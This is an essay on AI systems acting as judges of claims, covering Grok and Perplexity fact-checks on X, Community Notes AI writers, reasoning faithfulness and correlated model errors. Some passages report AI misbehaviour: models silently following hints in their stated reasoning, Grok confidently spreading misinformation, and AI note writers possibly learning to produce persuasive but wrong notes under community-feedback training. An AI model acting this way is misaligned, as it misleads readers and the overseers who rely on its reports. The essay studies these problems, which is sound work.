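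Each of the six models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the sites it rated unreliable. They agreed less often on the sites it rated reliable. GPT-4o mini called 32% of those unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. Since the test contained 1,188 reliable and 1,098 unreliable sites, only about 70% of Llama's "unreliable" verdicts can have matched NewsGuard's. All six models also called reliable right-leaning sites unreliable more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones.

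Removing the homepage lowered the scores surprisingly little. Gemini 1.5 Flash had an F1 score of 0.78 with only the web address, compared with 0.86 when it had the page. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 without the page and 0.79 with it.

Loru and colleagues also put people and a model through the same procedure. Fifty Italian speakers with no training in assessing credibility chose five of six criteria and ranked them by importance. Each person then browsed six Italian news sites, scored them on those criteria and decided whether each was reliable. Software agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same steps. On the 27 sites that both groups rated, the agents identified every site NewsGuard considered unreliable but did poorly on the reliable ones. The people's verdicts did not meaningfully agree with NewsGuard's. Both groups ranked factual accuracy first. After that, the agents favoured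 transparency about ownership, which people often ranked last, while people gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing.

Loru and colleagues conclude that models rely on word associations and statistical patterns instead of interpreting what they read in context. One of the team put it more bluntly in Scientific American: "Where a human judges, a model correlates." They also warn of "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises when plausibility replaces verification.

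The data support a narrower conclusion, that a high score on well-known sites is weak evidence of how a model would rate a new one. The test with web addresses shows that a model can match many of NewsGuard's ratings from memory. But an editor could also rate a familiar newspaper without opening it, and that wouldn't mean the editor can't judge. Loru and colleagues also had the models list keywords to explain their ratings. The models listed "sensationalism" and "conspiracy" for unreliable sites, and a careful person applying NewsGuard's standards might choose the same words.

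The comparison with people is even weaker evidence of how models judge. Loru and colleagues took people's ranking accuracy first as a likely sign of deliberation, but attributed the agents' also putting accuracy first to patterns learned in training. The experiment recorded only a ranking in both cases. If anything, the people relied more on surface features than the agents did, since professional fact-checkers check who owns a site. The errors on right-leaning sites are better evidence for Loru and colleagues' view, because they suggest that political vocabulary affected verdicts that should have depended on editorial standards. A direct test would be to change a homepage's political language, but not its sourcing or corrections policy, and see whether the rating changes.

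### The argument that models do not judge

The claim that models only correlate is part of a more general argument against deferring to them:

1. To judge a critique is to accept or reject it because of the reasons for and against it.
2. A language model's output depends on statistical regularities in text.
3. A system whose output depends on such regularities does not respond to reasons.
4. A language model therefore does not judge critiques.
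5. Readers should defer only to something that judges.
6. Readers should therefore not defer to a language model's verdict on a critique.

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defends the core of this argument. It describes models as systems that complete patterns, moving from one piece of language to the next without forming beliefs about the world.

Almost everyone accepts that models learn from regularities in text, but people disagree about whether this prevents them from responding to reasons. Sound arguments have regularities too, and a model that has learned them may change its verdict when the reasons change. The verifier that Shao and colleagues trained found real flaws in new proofs, which it could hardly have done by noticing suspicious words. But GPT-5.4 accepted a bad objection that sounded technical and rejected a good one that began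 "no really". These results suggest that models respond to reasons in some tasks and to wording in others. Researchers can measure how much each matters by changing an argument's substance while keeping its style, and then doing the reverse.

Anyone who objects that a model is only imitating a judge, even when it changes its verdict at the right moments, needs to explain why readers should care about the difference if the verdicts are the same.

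### The case against AI judges in court

In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi of Yale Law School offers such an explanation for courts. He imagines a "syntax monster" that can predict, word for word, what a human judge would write, using only patterns in existing texts. A court puts the monster in charge, and it orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. Tom asks why. The true answer is that certain strings of characters tend to follow others, which explains how the ruling came about but gives Tom no reason to pay. A human judge who cites a rule may have misread it, and the rule may be unjust, but the judge has at least tried to justify the order. Ebrahimi Afrouzi requires only that attempt, and argues that a system that works by correlation can't make it, even if the system never makes a mistake.

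The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, whom Ebrahimi Afrouzi quotes, thinks persuasive written reasons are enough, whatever process produced the ruling. Readers already struggle to tell a model's justifications from a person's. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices and guessed whether a person or a model had written each one. They did better than chance but were right less than 75% of the time.

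Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that reasons added after a ruling are not its basis. In a hard case, a court could defend several outcomes, and part of what makes one of them right is that the court reached it by weighing reasons. A human judge could do that weighing by deciding each case from scratch, but the AI judge would then be redundant.

He admits that juries are a problem for this view, because jurors vote in secret and never explain their verdict. One of his tentative answers is that juries decide questions of fact, for which correlations can be a proper basis. He also has no objection to the monster replacing an economist who predicts the market. If he is right, his argument still allows a reader to accept a model's verdict on whether the journal retracted the trial. His argument is stronger when a verdict imposes something on people, such as the removal of a post, or settles a question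 that has no correct answer in advance. The objection that the money should go to animals may raise such a question.

The argument also depends on whether the system works by correlation. Ebrahimi Afrouzi accepts a human judge who applies rules mechanically, but denies that AI can do the same, because he thinks it only predicts what people would decide. That description fits his example of a moderation system that predicts which posts people would flag. It does not fit the program in Ryu and colleagues' study that checked whether a reviewer's premises implied the conclusion, because that program applied rules of logic and did not predict anyone's opinion. A language model that writes out a rule and applies it could resemble either system, depending on whether the written steps affect its verdict.

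### What a track record can justify

Reliabilists reject the premise that readers should defer only to something that judges. They hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. A thermometer doesn't respond to reasons, but people are right to believe the readings of a reliable one. *Grounds for trust* (2019) applies this theory to computer simulations, and Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) extends it to algorithms in general. Durán holds that a person can be justified in believing a reliable algorithm's output without knowing how the algorithm works.

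Durán doesn't think a high test score is enough to show that a model is reliable. He discusses a network that two computer scientists trained in 2016 to separate criminals from non-criminals using about 1,850 identity photos. It had a ROC-AUC of 0.954. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had originally found a real pattern in the photos. But facial features are no basis for believing that someone is a criminal, however well the network sorts those photos. Durán therefore looks for further signs of reliability, including sound methods, competent developers and scrutiny by other researchers, much as people trust a microscope partly because its makers used the laws of optics to build it.

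The main weakness of a track record is that it covers only cases like those in the test. Suppose that an AI judge has assessed 1,000 objections, of which 900 concerned reasoning and 100 concerned recent events. It was right about 97% of the objections to reasoning but only 50% of those about recent events. Its overall accuracy is 92.3%:

(0.97 × 900 + 0.50 × 100) / 1,000 = 0.923

A reader who asks a model about last month's retraction should expect it to be right half the time, even if it is right 92% of the time overall. A breakdown of accuracy by category helps only if the testers thought to record it. Loru and colleagues would have missed the models' errors on right-leaning sites if they had measured only overall agreement with NewsGuard.

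Human experts also meet unfamiliar cases, but they can often recognise them as unusual, while several of the models in earlier experiments gave verdicts when they should have abstained. Knowing how a device works can also justify trusting it beyond the cases in a test. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) ties legitimate authority to an adequate understanding of what a technology does, and notes that many people rely on calculators instead of doing their own arithmetic. An engineer can explain why a calculator will correctly add two numbers that nobody has added before, but nobody can yet give a comparable explanation of why a language model will be right about a new objection.

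Even a reliable model need not replace the reader's own judgement entirely. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that a model's output should count as one reason among others. Suppose the reader has no initial view of whether an objection is sound, the model is right 90% of the time and the reader 60%, and their errors are independent. If the model accepts the objection and the reader rejects it, the odds that it is sound are:

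(0.90 / 0.10) × (0.40 / 0.60) = 6 to 1

The reader should still side with the model, but with 86% confidence instead of 90%. If the reader has evidence that is right 99% of the time, such as the journal's own notice, the odds become 11 to 1 against the model. A reader who had agreed to defer completely would have to ignore the notice.

### Who answers for the verdict

People who rely on a doctor or a witness have more to go on than a record of correct answers. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) argues that someone who makes an assertion stakes some reputation on it and accepts questions about it, and concludes that nobody stands behind LLM-generated text in this way. Other people can ask a speaker what they meant, compare the answer with what others say, and trace the claim to its source, which may reveal that two accusers are repeating the same third person. When a chatbot reports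 a retraction from memory, the reader may have no way to trace the claim.

Chatbots do some of what we expect of people who make assertions. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) points out that they can defend a claim, explain it and retract it under challenge. But they don't face the social consequences, such as losing a job or friends, that a person can face for making a false claim. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) considers the view that a sentence can pass on knowledge as long as a reliable state of information caused it, whether or not the system has beliefs or intentions. On this view, a chatbot's answer could be a source of knowledge, but the argument again depends on the chatbot's reliability.

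The person or organisation operating the model can accept responsibility instead. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) holds that models inherit the products of human testimony but not a witness's standing, and that review and correction can begin when a person or institution takes up the output. If a newspaper publishes a model's verdict on the bed-net critique under its own name, it can answer the critic's complaint and print a correction, and it may lose readers if it is often wrong.

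The essay on testimony replies that anyone who has investigated a model's claims thoroughly enough to vouch for them could write something better, and anyone who hasn't should not publish them. That is a good objection to a blogger who pastes in a chatbot's answer. It is less convincing for an operator that issues thousands of verdicts, because the operator can vouch for the process without checking each one. It might publish its error rate for each kind of objection and promise to investigate complaints. Unless it disclaims responsibility for every error, readers would then have the operator's word that the process is reliable, but not that a particular verdict is correct.

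### What a model's written reasoning reveals

AI judges usually explain their verdicts, and a reader may assume the explanation describes how the model reached its answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes this accurately. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) identifies two ways reasoning can be unfaithful. It can include considerations that did not affect the answer, or leave out ones that did.

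Researchers often test for omissions in a model's stated reasoning by adding a hint that a certain answer is right and checking whether the model adopts it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews such experiments and reports that models frequently follow the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. A user who writes "I think this critic is wrong, but please check" may be giving the same kind of hint. The model could then reject the critique because of the hint but cite only passages from the post.

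Other tests alter the written reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls reasoning necessary if changing it changes the answer. If researchers insert a mistake into a calculation and the answer stays the same, the model may have taken its answer straight from the question, or it may have corrected the mistake, as the models in Silver and colleagues' experiments did. This test can therefore make useful reasoning look unnecessary.

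How faithful a model's written reasoning is, meaning how well it reflects the way the model reached its answer, varies with the task. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, models sometimes keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer, but their reasoning tends to be faithful when they need it to solve the problem. A long calculation that the model could not do in one step is therefore more likely to be faithful than a paragraph on why an objection seems unimportant. *Lie to Me* (2026) also relates faithfulness to the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) reports that larger models were generally more faithful in earlier tests, but *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites evidence that they may be less so.

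A reader can also test a model's explanation by editing the post and asking again. *Position* (2026) describes a version of this test that changes the factor the model called decisive. Suppose the model writes that the retraction hardly matters because the post cites three other trials. If it gives the same verdict after the reader deletes those citations, the trials probably weren't decisive. The test can mislead when a model has two good reasons and either would be enough, because removing one should not change the verdict.

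Even an unfaithful explanation can be useful, because it gives the reader premises to check. The judge's answer about the retraction depends on the claims that the post cites three other trials, that those trials are sound, and that they support the figure of $4,000. The reader can confirm the first claim by reading the post and assess the other two by reading the trials. *Epistemic Alignment* (2025) makes a similar point about citations, without which users have only the model's general reliability to go on. A reader who finds that all three claims are true has good reason to think that the figure survives the retraction, however the model arrived at its answer, and no longer has to defer to the model.

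Checking the stated premises does not reveal what the judge left out. For example, all three trials might have taken place in districts with far more malaria than the one in the post, in which case they would support the $4,000 figure for those districts rather than for the post's. Asking a second person or model for the strongest case against the verdict might reveal the omission.

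## When one AI system decides contested posts alone

Someone who consults a chatbot in private can still ask a second model, or a person, for the best case against its verdict. On X, formerly Twitter, AI verdicts appear in public without prior approval. A user who doubts a post replies "@grok is this true?", and Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers underneath, usually within about a minute. Perplexity, which makes an AI search tool, has run a similar account. An obvious objection is that one system decides the verdict alone.

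### Five roles

In a jury trial, the judge decides what the law requires and the jury decides what happened. Settling a dispute about a post can also be split among different people, since it involves at least five roles.

| Role | In the bed-net dispute | What may go unnoticed if one system does everything |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the case | Examining this post and not a rival charity's | One side's posts get most of the scrutiny |
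| Gathering evidence | Looking for the journal's retraction notice | The search missed a document |
| Finding facts | Deciding whether the notice concerns the cited trial | The system confused two trials |
| Applying the rule | Deciding whether the figure of 500 deaths is "misleading" | The standard changes from post to post |
| Hearing the appeal | Reconsidering after the author objects | The first verdict was wrong |

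A user who tags Grok chooses which post it judges. Grok then gathers the evidence, determines the facts, applies the rule and, if the post's author protests in a reply, decides the appeal. That appeal offers little protection, because if Grok's first search missed a retraction notice, its second may miss it too. A separate reviewer might know where journals publish such notices. Huang and colleagues also found that models struggle to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback.

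When users choose which posts to check, a larger share of the verdicts are "true" than when professional fact-checkers choose. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) examined a 10% random sample of requests that asked Grok to verify a post in January and February 2026. Of the posts that Grok called either true or false, it called 51.4% true. Professional fact-checkers choose their own cases, and only 8% of the verdicts in a collection from 39 organisations were "true". Someone who read only the professionals' work might conclude that almost every doubted claim is false. The 51.4% figure depends on Grok's own verdicts, but a Perplexity model given a sample of the same posts agreed with about four in five of the true and false verdicts it could assess.

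### How often Grok and Perplexity agree

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language requests to the two bots for fact-checks between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the bots and mostly concerned politics, economics and current events.

Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts they both rated. On 13.6%, one rated the post true and the other rated it false. They disagreed less sharply on the remaining third. Unless a post is ambiguous, at least one bot is wrong when one says true and the other says false, so their error rates across all the posts they both rated must average at least 6.8%. The real average is probably higher, because this minimum excludes posts on which both bots made the same mistake.

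Renault and colleagues also compared the bots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok's ratings matched the fact-checkers' 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers matched each other 64.0% of the time. When two fact-checkers disagree, even a perfect judge can match only one of them, so these figures don't show that Grok was wrong about 45% of the posts.

A sample of 100 posts also leaves a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so Grok's true rate of agreement could be anywhere from 45% to 64%. That is too imprecise to show which bot is better, or how well either does on a single subject such as health, which might account for only a handful of the posts. The sample does show that the bots often disagree with professionals. Renault and colleagues found that both bots fell significantly short of the fact-checkers' agreement with each other, but that result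 may not hold. According to Wack and Warren, a version of the study from September 2026 has 1,555,275 requests and 188 rated posts, on which Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. That 1.4-point gap is much smaller than the margin of error, which is still about 7 points.

In the earlier analysis, Renault and colleagues also tested Grok through its API, the interface developers use to send questions directly to a model. The API versions agreed with fact-checkers more often than the public bot did, and about as often as fact-checkers agreed with each other. A model's good score in a laboratory test therefore does not show that the bot answering people on X is equally good.

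Readers usually can't check Grok's evidence. Wack and Warren had another model classify Grok's answers and found that only 30.4% named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest cited nothing. If Grok replies that "reports confirm" the bed-net trial was retracted, the author has no document to dispute.

### The operator's influence

The company that runs an AI judge can change the judge's verdicts by changing its instructions. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, into answers to unrelated questions. International Business Times' *Grok Shows 'Flaws' In Fact-checking Israel-Iran War* reports that its developer, xAI, blamed an "unauthorized modification". In an interview carried by The Sun Malaysia, Angie Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, said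 she was especially concerned about how Grok had handled sensitive requests after receiving instructions to give pre-authorised answers. In July, Grok posted hate speech, and Poynter, an American journalism institute, concluded that xAI's instructions to the model had probably contributed, along with the material it draws on.

Users can't find out who changed the bot's instructions by asking it. When the AI expert David Caswell asked Grok who might have changed its instructions, it named Musk as the most likely culprit. That answer was a guess unless somebody had given Grok a record of the edits.

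Musk has also publicly pressed Grok over its choice of sources. After it cited Media Matters, a liberal watchdog he has targeted in lawsuits, he wrote, "Your sourcing is terrible." But there is little sign that Grok's everyday fact-checks simply follow his opinions. Mantzarlis (2026) found in *Who gets Grokked the most?* that Grok still relied on Wikipedia and Reuters, both of which Musk has disparaged. Renault and colleagues found that both Grok and Perplexity were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate, as were professional fact-checkers and crowds in earlier research. The incidents of 2025 therefore show that changes to Grok's instructions can distort its answers, but they do not show that its verdicts consistently favour Musk's views.

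It is easy to slant a fact-checking bot deliberately. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built left-leaning and right-leaning versions from the same model, GPT-5.1. They told each version to reflect a political outlook and restricted its searches to sympathetic news sites, such as *The Guardian* and *Mother Jones* for the left-leaning version and Fox News and Breitbart for the right-leaning one. The operator had therefore interfered with two of the five roles, gathering evidence and applying the rule, before anyone asked a question.

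A newspaper owner who wants slanted fact-checks needs editors and reporters to cooperate, and they can refuse, resign or tell the public. A bot's operator can change every later answer with one edit, and users may notice only if the result is as strange as Grok's answers about South Africa. People inside the company can still object, and outsiders can compare answers over time, but both checks are slower than a colleague's refusal to sign off on a story.

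### False evidence and breaking news

People who spread a claim on X may also supply some of the evidence Grok uses to judge it, because Grok draws on current discussions on the platform (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026, *Asking Grok*). If many accounts repeat one invented report, a careless judge may count them as independent sources.

Researchers have long worried that governments could use the same approach to plant falsehoods in chatbots' answers. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports fairly reassuring results from a test in which NPR and NewsGuard asked popular chatbots 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. On average, the chatbots correctly debunked about three-quarters of them. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had actually shelled, every chatbot rejected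 the premise. The chatbots also left false stories unchallenged less often than traditional search engines did, but the AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than the search engines.

A model that does well on average can still repeat some falsehoods after a correction has been published. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about fake content and false claims. The models gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact had written about those claims.

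Fast-moving events cause more trouble, because reliable reports may not exist when people start asking. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) covers about 130,000 posts from the first days of that conflict. Users asked Grok about an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport. International Business Times reports that Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the destruction within the same minute, and variously placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Because these answers went to different people, a user could get one verdict with no sign that Grok had given someone else the opposite one.

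People can also treat Grok's verdicts as evidence. *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (Chopra, Dubey and Pestre, 2025) describes an AI-generated video of a giant anaconda in the Amazon that Grok called genuine, citing scientific expeditions. Many users then cited Grok as proof that the snake was real. If Grok later searches those posts for evidence, it may find its own mistake repeated confidently.

Breaking news remained a problem in 2026. Mantzarlis reports that Grok confidently spread misinformation about the Bondi Beach attack and American strikes on Iran, and that X's head of product has publicly corrected it. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that manipulated content was far more common during that year's war with Iran than in earlier conflicts and reached far more people.

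### Shared errors and the jury calculation

One remedy for a fallible judge is to add more judges. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, which nearly halves the error rate. This is the idea behind the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. But if the three judges are identical, they make the same mistakes, and the majority is right only 80% of the time.

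Real models fall somewhere in between. In the middle row of this table, the three judges give identical verdicts on a random half of the cases and judge the other half independently.

| How the judges make mistakes | Majority is right | All three are wrong | A unanimous verdict is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 89.6% | 0.8% | 98.5% |
| Identically half the time | 84.8% | 10.4% | 86.3% |
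| Identically every time | 80.0% | 20.0% | 80.0% |

The last column matters most to a reader who asks three chatbots about a post and gets the same answer from each. The reader can be almost certain of that answer if the chatbots' errors are independent, but if the chatbots are identical, three answers are no better evidence than one.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On a second set, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Better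 models may therefore gain less from checking each other.

Some of this overlap occurs because the questions have tempting wrong answers. People choose these too, so a rate above chance does not prove that models are unusually alike. The measure also doesn't show how often two models get the same question wrong, which the jury calculation requires.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a jury of 15 models. The majority chose the right answer to 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model got 90.5% right. That comparison is a little unfair to the jury, because it included weaker models and a user may not know in advance which model is best. But if 15 judges were each right only 70% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right about 95% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the majority did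 not always choose it.

Studies of forecasting have found a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Earlier research put the figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. The people and the models answered different questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

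Grok and Perplexity disagree too often to count as one judge, but they can still make the same mistake. During the 2025 Israel-Iran war, users asked both bots whether China had sent military cargo planes to Tehran. International Business Times, citing NewsGuard, reports that both wrongly answered yes. A second bot is therefore more useful when it disagrees, because the contradiction gives readers a reason to look for the source themselves. When the bots agree, both may be relying on the same false report.

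### How AI verdicts affect readers

Experiments suggest that an AI's wrong verdicts influence readers. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested how ChatGPT's fact-checks affected 2,159 people's responses to 40 headlines. ChatGPT identified false headlines well, but its fact-checks did not make people better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and believed dubious headlines more when it said it was unsure. The study later appeared in PNAS, and DeVerna told PsyPost (*ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*) that it used a now-outdated version of ChatGPT.

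Newer experiments find that AI fact-checks help when they are right. He and colleagues had 705 Americans rate their trust in political headlines, question one of the slanted bots about them and then rate them again. Correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines and lowered it in false ones, even when the bot's politics differed from the participant's. The bot's politics made a difference only when a true headline came from the side opposite the participant's, in which case a bot from that opposite side raised trust in it less.

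But wrong and inconclusive answers also changed people's trust. This complicates the advice that an AI judge should abstain when it lacks evidence, because readers may take "unverifiable" as a hint that the claim is true or false. An abstaining judge should therefore say what evidence is missing. For example, "I could not find the journal's retraction list" is less likely to mislead than "this claim is unverified".

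Telling readers that a verdict came from AI is unlikely to make them much more cautious. In *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, Chae and Tewksbury (2024) ran three experiments with 3,978 people and found that fact-checks still persuaded readers who knew AI had been involved.

People may respond to a fact-check differently, however, when they know which AI wrote it. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks from the bots improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. On X, the people who ask Grok are much more likely to be Republicans, and those who ask Perplexity are much more likely to be Democrats.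 If each side accepts only its own bot's verdicts, the bots will settle few arguments between the two sides.

A wrong label can also spread separately from the post it labels. In October 2025, MSNBC posted a clip of a large protest in Boston, and an AI-written draft of a Community Note, X's crowd-sourced correction, claimed the footage was from 2017. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that the draft was wrong and that X's system never approved it. Screenshots spread anyway, Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted, and people accused MSNBC of manipulation.

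### The case for fast AI verdicts

Without Grok, most doubted posts would probably get no verdict. Of the 29,294 posts in Wack and Warren's final sample, 84.4% had no Community Note and only 3.3% displayed one to the public. Grok answered 30,390 requests about the same posts, after a median delay of 59 seconds. When X displayed a note, it typically appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok. Professional fact-checkers are unlikely to ever check a post about bed nets in a single district.

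Human verdicts are also a less certain standard than critics of AI sometimes assume. In the two versions of Renault and colleagues' study, the professionals agreed with each other only 59% to 64% of the time. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI-written news, found only moderate agreement among experts who checked individual claims (alpha = 0.39). Its AI judge tended to reject claims that the experts accepted. When a fact-checker reviewed more than 200 of these disagreements, 60% were either errors that the AI had correctly flagged or ambiguous claims. One article, for example, said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained.

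Grok also tells people when a post is true, which most fact-checkers rarely do. Someone who doubts a true warning about a contaminated water supply needs a correction as much as someone who believes a false one.

Grok's coverage is an advantage only if Grok can recognise the questions it shouldn't answer. In Wack and Warren's sample, it declined to give a verdict on only 2.1% of the posts it responded to, and gave a mixed verdict on another 20.0%. Many posts concern recent or disputed events, so a refusal rate that low suggests that Grok often gives verdicts on weak evidence. If 5% of the answers to 1,671,841 requests were wrong, about 84,000 answers would be wrong, although Bobek and colleagues found that most of Grok's replies reach only small audiences.

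AI verdicts may also weaken the human checks on them. Bobek and colleagues see Grok as an early complement to Community Notes. But Indicator, a publication about digital deception, describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou which found that the numbers of Community Notes contributors, notes and ratings all fell in the three months after Grok's launch, compared with the earlier trend. Something else may have caused the decline, but if Grok did, it left fewer human judgements that could have exposed its mistakes.

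Grok could answer quickly and cover as many posts without holding every role it has now. It could still answer within a minute if it had to link to its evidence and somebody else heard the appeals. Most answers would never be appealed, so the reviewers would have far fewer cases than Grok does.

X's changes in 2026 have not clearly moved in that direction. At busy times it now limits Grok's replies to paying subscribers, according to Wack and Warren, so users who can't afford a subscription may be unable to ask about a post. In July, Musk announced that X would send a direct message to people who had interacted with a post that a Community Note later corrected, as Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026) reports. Similar messages would help correct Grok's answers, since a person who received a wrong verdict in the first minute may never see a better one the next day.

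*X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X is also testing an automated system to detect and tag posts that may be AI-generated. Readers may disbelieve a real photograph because of such a tag, even though the tag concerns how a post was made and not whether its claims are true. When users call on Grok, their one remaining role is to choose which posts it judges, and under the new system X's software would make that choice too. A photographer could then receive a damaging label that no reader had asked for, which makes it more important that someone other than the detection system can review it.

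## AI note writers and human raters on X

X also runs a fact-checking system, Community Notes, in which AI can write a correction but cannot publish it. Volunteers and approved AI accounts write short notes about posts they consider misleading. Other volunteers rate the notes, and X displays a note under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. When Grok answers a user directly, by contrast, its answer appears without raters approving it first.

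Community Notes began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, according to *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study of seven months of data by the R Street Institute, a think tank. It opened to AI writers in July 2025, according to Indicator. Less than a year later, AI accounts were writing at least half of the notes that readers saw.

### From request to visible note

If enough users request a note on the bed-net post, X adds it to a list of posts that AI writers can write notes for. X's developer documentation describes tools for fetching this list, testing a draft and submitting the note. Human contributors can write about a post as soon as they notice it.

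The AI writer then has to find evidence and decide whether the post needs a note. Li and Bakker (2026) built such a writer and describe its design in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. Grok-4-fast searched the web and X, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini read the results. GPT-5-mini declined to write notes on 29.0% of the posts because it judged that people were unlikely to find them misleading, and on another 6.9% because there was too little evidence. It wrote notes on the rest, and software checked each note's links, its length and whether it sounded like opinion. For the bed-net post, the note might report that the journal has retracted the trial and link to the notice.

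Raters mark each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and can tick reasons such as "good sources" or "note not needed". The bridging algorithm turns the ratings into a score. X displays the note to everyone if the score is high enough, and labels it "not helpful" if the ratings are clearly negative. Until either happens, the note's status is "needs more ratings", and ordinary readers don't see it. In R Street Institute's data, 71.5% of AI notes and 79.5% of human notes had this status.

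### How the bridging algorithm scores a note

In a simple majority vote, whichever side had more raters could publish its own notes and bury the other side's. The bridging algorithm prevents this by estimating how much of each rating reflects the rater's viewpoint. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give its core formula, which predicts the rating that user u will give to note n:

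r_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The overall mean, μ, reflects how readily raters call notes helpful. The rater intercept, i_u, is higher for raters who approve of most notes and lower for harsh critics.

The rater factor f_u stands for the rater's viewpoint, and the note factor f_n for the note's slant. Their product raises the predicted rating when they have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs. The algorithm infers both factors from people's ratings. Li and Bakker explain that in practice negative rater factors correspond to left-leaning patterns and positive ones to right-leaning patterns.

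A note's helpfulness score is its intercept, i_n, the appeal that remains after the formula accounts for generous raters and shared viewpoints.

An invented example with two notes illustrates the effect. Each rater's factor is either −1 or +1, μ is 0.2, and i_u is 0.1 for every rater.

| Note | i_n | f_n | Predicted rating from a rater at −1 | Predicted rating from a rater at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
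| Links to the retraction notice | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Mocks the charity's politics | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |

If nine out of ten raters are at +1, the mocking note has an average rating of 0.9, higher than the 0.8 for the note about the retraction. But the mocking note's score is only 0.2, compared with 0.5 for the other note. According to X's help page, enough contributors from different points of view must rate a note helpful for it to be displayed. The algorithm applies this condition as a minimum score. If the minimum were 0.40, X would display the note about the retraction but not the mocking one.

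The R Street Institute describes a further filter that holds back notes whose early ratings split sharply along political lines, so a note can fail to appear even if most of its raters support it.

### The argument that raters confer trust

Li and colleagues argue that X can let AI write notes without losing the public's trust. In their view, people trust a note because a varied group of users approved it, so it matters little who drafted it. They propose that both people and AI write notes but only people rate them. Without human raters, AI notes could become another form of top-down fact-checking, which many people already distrust. The paper does not test its claim about why people trust notes. Three of its nine authors work on Community Notes at X.

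The argument is plausible for a single finished note. A rater who didn't write a note about a retraction can still judge it by following the link. But raters can't approve a note that nobody wrote, and they mostly see the evidence that the writer chose. If an AI writer covered every mistake by one charity and none by its rival, readers would get a false picture of the two charities even if raters judged each note fairly. The people who configure AI writers therefore keep much of the power to choose cases and gather evidence, even though raters make the final decision.

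Li and colleagues also acknowledge that an AI writer could learn to produce notes that are persuasive but wrong. Their proposed method for training AI writers, reinforcement learning from community feedback, could encourage this. A model would predict how different kinds of raters would respond to a draft, calculate the note intercept from those predictions, and reward the writer for a high intercept. Such training would reward accuracy only to the extent that raters can recognise it.

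### A field test on X

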